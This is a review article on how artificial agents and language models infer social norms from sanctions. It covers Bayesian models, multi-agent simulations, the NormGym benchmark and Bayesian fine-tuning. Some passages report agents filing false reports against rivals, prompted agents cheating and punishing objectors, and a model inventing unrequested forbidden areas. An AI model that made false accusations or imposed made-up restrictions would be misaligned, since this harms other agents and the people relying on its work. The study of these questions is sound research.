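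The learning is simple Bayesian counting. A member who has effectively seen α punishers and β non-punishers, including the counts that represent the prior, estimates the share of punishers as

α / (α + β)

Suppose something shakes a member's confidence, so that the counts are only 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is 0.6, but one bystander who fails to punish lowers it to 0.4, and staying starts to look like a mistake. With counts of 30 and 20, the same event would lower it only to 0.59. Silly rules let the member rebuild the counts safely. If nine in ten interactions concern silly rules, the member sees about ten bystanders for each important interaction. If six of those ten punish, the counts of 1.2 and 0.8 become 7.2 and 4.8, so the estimate is still 0.6 but rests on six times as much evidence.

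Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if signalling a willingness to punish is free, members lose almost nothing by starting out uncertain as silly rules come to dominate. They also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents at a time.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| Members are confident, and rightly so | 0.6 | Harmful unless signalling is very cheap |
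| Members lose confidence for no good reason | 0.6 | More groups survive, and they keep more members |
| Members lose confidence because enforcement really has fallen | 0.4 | Groups break up faster, which is better for their members |

In the second situation, where signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising.

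Punishers lose some payoff with every signal, so the size of that loss matters. When enforcement is at 0.6, an important interaction is worth about 0.1 to a member on average, since the member is the victim half the time and then gains 0.2. With nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher who loses 0.02 per signal loses about 0.2 in total, which is more than the 0.1 gained. At 0.0005 per signal, the total loss is only 0.005.

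Minor rules can therefore be a good way for a newcomer to learn the enforcement rate, which determines how much to infer when an act goes unpunished. But the model assumes that a punisher punishes every kind of violation. A town that is strict about hats may be relaxed about unpaid debts, in which case evidence about enforcement of one rule wouldn't apply to the other. A cautious learner would estimate separate enforcement rates for different kinds of rule, and let evidence about one rate change its estimate of another only to the extent that the two have tended to be correlated.

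Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when many machines join a human group and ignore its silly rules. Even if the machines harm nobody directly, they might leave people with less evidence about whether anyone still enforces the important rules.

### Learning from sanctions without rules

Agents can also acquire norms without representing any rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 neural networks by trial and error in a world with berries to eat. Each berry gives a reward of 4, but berries of one colour are poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry starts to get a reward of only 1 from each berry 100 steps later.

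Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. In a second condition, eating the berry left a mark on the eater that only others could see. An agent gained 15 for punishing a marked agent, who lost 35, but lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. Agents in this condition learned to avoid the berry.

A third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry. During the middle part of training, these groups collected more reward than groups with only the useful taboo, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice, since chasing and punishing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, and an extra taboo gives agents more chances to learn it. With better enforcement, everyone then learns to avoid the poison sooner. In the earlier Bayesian model, silly rules instead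 help members learn whether others will enforce the rules.

In the previous study, the researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead let the content of the norms emerge. Each agent sees all the punishments in the group and trains a classifier network to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent gets a small reward for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't.

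In one of their games, berries grow faster when most of them are the same colour. Half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more. But some of these groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early accidents of planting and punishing had reinforced themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It resembles the three diners' mistake, with the learners' punishments playing the role of the diners' returned trays.

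The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps because groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined. The classifiers may have lost what they had learned about a norm once everybody stopped breaking it, because they no longer received examples of violations. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this problem, since its probability for a rule doesn't change without new evidence.

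| | Oldenburg and Tan | Vinitsky and colleagues | Köster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents start with | A model of the world and 68 candidate rules | Images, and a motive to punish as the group does | Images, and a reward for punishing marked offenders |
| Experience needed | Tens to hundreds of steps | 50 million steps for the classifier, about 450 million in all | Hundreds of millions of steps |
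| What it can explain | Fast learning of rules with conditions and deadlines | How a group comes to punish the same things | How enforcement and compliance develop as skills |
| What it leaves out | Sanctions, and where the wish to comply comes from | Norms that a single image can't reveal | Where the norms come from |

The Bayesian agents needed far less experience than the networks, but the comparison favours them. They already knew how the world worked and had the right rules on their list, while the networks had to learn from raw images even how to walk to a berry. The Bayesian agents also do far more computing per step, because they plan for every candidate rule. Still, a newcomer that breaks norms millions of times while learning would not be useful to a real community. A sensible design might use trial and error to learn general skills in simulation, and Bayesian inference to learn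 the local rules on arrival.

### Enforcement among language-model agents

Work since 2025 has moved to groups of language models, which already contain a great deal of information about human norms. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes studies in which populations of these agents settled on shared conventions with nobody in charge. The groups developed strong preferences for particular conventions even when individual agents had none. A large enough committed minority could also switch the whole population to a different convention.

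Sanctions have had mixed effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a public goods game, in which members decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. They can then pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give that member 1. Each member would rather someone else paid to punish, and models trained to reason step by step tended to free-ride. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that in another experiment, Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. It also describes a 2024 study by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish those who failed to punish cheats. When the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, nearly everyone cheated in two of ten runs, and the agents punished whoever objected to the cheating. A newcomer who learned from sanctions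 alone in one of those groups would have inferred a norm against honesty.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* cautions that a model whose prompt mentions a "public goods game" probably recognises the game from its training, so its behaviour may reflect that training more than anything it learned from the group.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that can report each other for breaking stated norms. Half of the agents in each simulation were badly behaved. Some of these had extra training only on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, the badly behaved agents filed false reports against their rivals, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. In a simulated fishery, the agents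 with the unrelated training reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

Removing an agent after one report treats the report as proof. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent and lowering it more steeply with each repeated false report. Their best version removed well-behaved agents at half the rate of the original rule, while removing the same share of bad ones. Keeping such a score is close to what a Bayesian learner does when it treats each accuser's honesty as unknown. The agents read the norms in their prompts, so the study doesn't test whether they could infer them. But on the marketing platform, a newcomer who took every removal as evidence of a violation would have concluded that honest advertising was against the rules.

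## How well language-model agents infer norms

A language model that waits its turn in a queue may have learned to do so from its training text, which contains many queues, rather than from the people ahead of it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* distinguishes norms that a group maintains itself from regularities that models inherit from human text, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart. Researchers therefore test norm inference with invented rules, such as a queue that must zigzag away from the counter or a duty to write "drendal" instead of "and". An agent that reliably follows one of these rules has almost certainly learned it from the group. Real communities also have many arbitrary rules, so the tests are less artificial than they sound.

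### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* puts the newcomer in a café drawn on a grid, with five to nine other agents. Every agent belongs to one of three groups, shown by shirt colour. The 50 norms come in four families.

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter |
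| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom one, blue by the right one |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café on errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm, and at least one other agent ignores it, so there are violations to observe. At every step the model outputs its best guess at the norm and a confidence between 0 and 1.

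The last guess then stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place the model hasn't seen. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so an agent can't succeed by luck. The table shows how often each agent reached both goals without a violation.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
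| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the errands were not the main obstacle for the strongest models. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, since its success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm.

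The paper's human figure uses the best of about four attempts at each norm (50 people tried two norms each, from a set of 25). It shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person does better than Opus 5. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, with a 40% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 87% of the time.

### How the models' beliefs changed

A judge model scored every written belief from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the true norm. For the stronger models, scores rose quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off well below the maximum, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their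 own experience.

In the café, every violation gets a cross and nobody receives one by mistake, so a Bayesian learner would learn as much from a cross given to someone else as from one given to the newcomer for the same move. The models learned less from crosses given to others, and had no good reason to.

A single compliant move usually provides less evidence than a sanction, so a smaller revision is reasonable after a compliant move. But the evidence accumulates, and two compliant moves are sometimes enough to justify a larger revision. For example, nine of the 50 norms concern the doors. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one of the nine is in force, and sees an orange agent leave by the right door and a green agent leave by the bottom door, both without a cross.

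| Candidate norm | After the orange agent leaves | After the green agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must use the left door | Ruled out | |
| Everyone must use the bottom door | Ruled out | |
| Everyone must use the right door | Possible | Ruled out |
| Nobody may use the left door | Possible | Possible |
| Nobody may use the bottom door | Possible | Ruled out |
| Nobody may use the right door | Ruled out | |
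| Orange left, green bottom, blue right | Ruled out | |
| Orange bottom, green right, blue left | Ruled out | |
| Orange right, green left, blue bottom | Possible | Ruled out |

The learner has identified the norm without seeing anybody break it.

The models had no such list and had to generate the candidates themselves. But an agent doesn't need a list to notice that its current guess is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's guess was that no agent may move within six cells of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves and none drew a cross, yet the model revised its guess only when it received a cross itself. If every violation were punished, the first of those moves would have refuted the guess. Even a learner that expected the group to punish only 2% of violations should have divided the odds of the rule by about 33 after all 173 moves, and one that expected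 10% should have divided them by about 80 million.

The design of the agent's memory may explain part of this. The prompts printed in the paper include a record of the model's last ten steps, plus up to five older steps at which it received a sanction. The record gives the other agents' positions but not their crosses, which appear only in the current image. Information about another agent's cross is therefore lost after one step, unless the model mentions it in its reasoning or its belief. The model also never received all 173 moves in a single prompt.

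A Bayesian learner could manage with so short a memory, because its posterior at step 60 already summarises what the first 60 steps revealed about each candidate. The language models carried forward one sentence and one number, in effect a point estimate with a confidence attached. When that guess failed, they had no second-best candidate supported by earlier steps, so they had to form a new guess from the last few steps.

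The scores are a limited measure of updating because they reflect only the content of the stated rule. If a model lost half its confidence in a wrong belief but didn't reword it, its score would not change. Another limitation is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models under test, though human raters agreed with about 70% of the 300 judgements they checked.

Sanctions on the agent itself don't always work either. In the simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), one agent received 54 of 57 sanctions in one study, and the median time from a sanction to the next crime was one hour of game time.

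### Training on other norms

*NormGym* also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The paper tried four kinds of exercise.

| Exercise | Score on the exercise before training | Score after training | Success in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
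| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choose and judge | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, but little of this carried over. The best result, 13.7%, is seven successes in 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms. The model's beliefs still barely changed after other agents' behaviour or sanctions. The exercise with a list may have helped so little because the list supplies hypotheses that a newcomer has to produce itself. The model also achieved only 44% of its errand goals after the best training, so these results are weak evidence of how similar training would affect a stronger model.

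### When the sanction is silence

Wynn and colleagues test norm inference in conversation. Two GPT-5 nano agents discuss 50 exam questions with a newcomer that runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The community has a norm about how to write messages. If the newcomer's message breaks it, the others answer "No response." and withhold their reasoning, which lowers the newcomer's score. The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part increasingly often.

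There are 48 norms, such as "include a tick symbol", "begin with 'gramblix'" and "use 'true' exactly twice". Exclusion is less informative than a red cross on a particular move, because it doesn't show which feature of the message caused the offence.

The simplest newcomer, which had only a memory of its last ten discussions to help it, largely failed to follow the norms, even with Claude Sonnet as the model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need a separate component for norms, which rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out, and they built four such components.

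| Component | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to resemble the members' messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | States a rule based on the members' messages, then rewrites the draft to fit it |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to find the rule |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then settles on a rule |

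All four followed the norms more often than the memory-only agent, but their prompts differed from its prompt as well as their architectures. The memory-only agent's prompt doesn't mention a norm, and only tells the agent to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if others won't engage. The prompts for three of the components mention that a hidden rule exists, and the prompt for the fourth tells it to match the others' style. The memory-only agent therefore had to discover that there was a norm as well as what it was. Giving it the same hint would show how much the extra component adds.

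Direct Edit did best, with messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues suspect that errors in Infer + Edit carry over from one stage to the next. This is a familiar weakness of relying on a single best guess, because if the stated rule is wrong, every message edited to fit it is likely to be wrong too.

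The agents followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or fixed phrase, 61% of the time, but followed norms that required exact word counts only 17% of the time. Miscounting probably explains some of that gap, since a model may correctly infer that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. It is harder to explain why Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm. The two rules have the same form, so a learner with a sensible prior should find them about equally easy to infer.

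### Habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members harmless quirks, such as always including a star. The better an agent followed the real norm, the more quirks it copied. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the agent's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". When the quirks became burdensome, such as including a sonnet within a 200-word limit, agents still copied them and followed the real norm much less often. Young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying takes more effort, according to research the paper cites.

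A Bayesian learner would use the messages that lack a quirk to judge whether it is a norm or one member's habit. Suppose two members write equally often, and one always includes a star while the other never does. If stars were required, with 95% compliance and 90% enforcement, a message with no star and no sanction would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If stars are one member's habit, the probability is 0.5, because half of all messages lack one. Each such message divides the odds of a star norm by 100, which outweighs seven messages with stars, since each of those multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

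*NormGym* seems to have found the opposite. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had followed perfectly, but gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

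The two findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably much stronger than the models that Wynn and colleagues used in their components, and a red cross directly marks the offending move. The *NormGym* test also covered only norms that the model had already mastered, where a distraction should do the least harm. The two papers also score copying differently. An agent in the café that pauses after every move can still reach its goals without a violation, so harmless copying doesn't lower its score, whereas Wynn and colleagues count every copied quirk.

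*NormGym*'s analysis of the final beliefs suggests that strong models infer extra rules. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's beliefs, 43% were spurious, and another 29% repeated general instructions from the prompt. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such extra rules often do no harm in a short test, but they would matter more if the newcomer had to cross one of the imaginary forbidden areas to do its job.

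### Is stated confidence calibrated?

An agent's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the beliefs it holds at 0.8 confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. Nobody seems to have checked whether agents' confidence in their beliefs about norms is calibrated. The *NormGym* models gave a confidence at every step and the judge scored 70,000 beliefs, but the paper doesn't compare the confidences with the scores. The long-held wrong beliefs suggest overconfidence, though a model might hold a belief at 0.3 for a hundred steps because it hasn't generated a better one.

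The comparison would simply involve grouping the beliefs by stated confidence and calculating the share of each group that the judge scored as essentially correct. However, consecutive beliefs in one run are nearly the same, so each model effectively provides 50 cases rather than 10,000.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether asking for confidence helps. On six norms, with Qwen3 8B in the Theory of Mind component, it raised norm-following from 20.0% to 20.9%, a negligible change given a standard error of about 15 points. But the component only displayed the number in later prompts, and no threshold or calculation used it. The experiment therefore shows that writing down a confidence does little by itself, but it didn't test what an agent would gain by weighing its confidence against the stakes.

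### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

Language models may be able to learn from examples how to update their beliefs better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which, over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's tastes are hidden, much like a group's norms. Without special training, most models barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that such models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

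Qiu and colleagues then trained models on example conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it made the recommendations of an exact Bayesian learner, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
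| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |

Training the assistant on the Bayesian model's guesses worked better than training it on correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. This is probably because the correct answer in the first round depends on tastes the assistant has no evidence about yet, whereas the Bayesian model's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

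In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) read an estimate of the user's tastes from each trained model's internal activity. When they replaced it with a different estimate, the model trained on Bayesian guesses changed or kept its recommendation as it should 77% of the time, against 52% for the model trained on correct answers, which is close to chance. When they used the estimates to calculate the best flight exactly, agreement with the Bayesian learner rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers. It rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, because that model was already using most of the information in its estimate.

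Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Bayesian's (0.61) than the other model's did (0.30). But both models' choices were more decisive than the Bayesian's, so their choice probabilities would be a poor guide to how uncertain their beliefs should be.

These results are encouraging, but inferring norms is a large step beyond them. The flight task has four features with five possible weights each, and all the hypotheses are fixed in advance. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly argues that a small model's match with exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks shows that a trained model can approximate the right updates in those tasks, but not that it will do so for any prompt in ordinary language.

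### Letting the model propose and Bayes' rule decide

Another approach has a separate program do the updating. In *BIRD* (2024), Feng, Zhou and colleagues had a language model list the factors that bear on a question, then computed the probability with a Bayesian network, a standard model of how uncertain factors depend on each other. The estimates were 30% better than those the language models gave directly.

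*Language and Experience* (2025) applies the idea to learning the rules of simple video games, where even five kinds of object allow more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets. The program keeps 20 candidate sets at a time. It repeatedly resamples them based on events in the game, so that probable sets multiply and improbable ones die out, and then makes small changes to the survivors. A language model guides these changes, so if another player has sent the message "yellow kills you", the program is more likely to try a rule in which yellow objects are deadly.

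A norm learner could work the same way. The language model would suggest rules that fit the setting, and the program would score each one against every move and sanction. The belief about moving near other groups would have lost nearly all its probability after the first few unpunished moves, however plausible the language model rated it. The program could also include "no norm" as a candidate, and drop the star and "velmish" while keeping the lightning symbol.

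The hybrid would still need the true rule among its candidates and a reliable way to decide whether a move breaks a rule written in ordinary language. With only 20 candidates, an unlucky early round could eliminate the true rule.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) offers a compromise between training and a separate program. It trains Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian agent that asks questions, and in one version the model writes a compact summary of the agent's probabilities before it acts. A newcomer in *NormGym* could carry a similar summary from step to step instead of its single sentence. Comparing the same agent with the full summary and with only the summary's top line would directly measure how much the full distribution helps.
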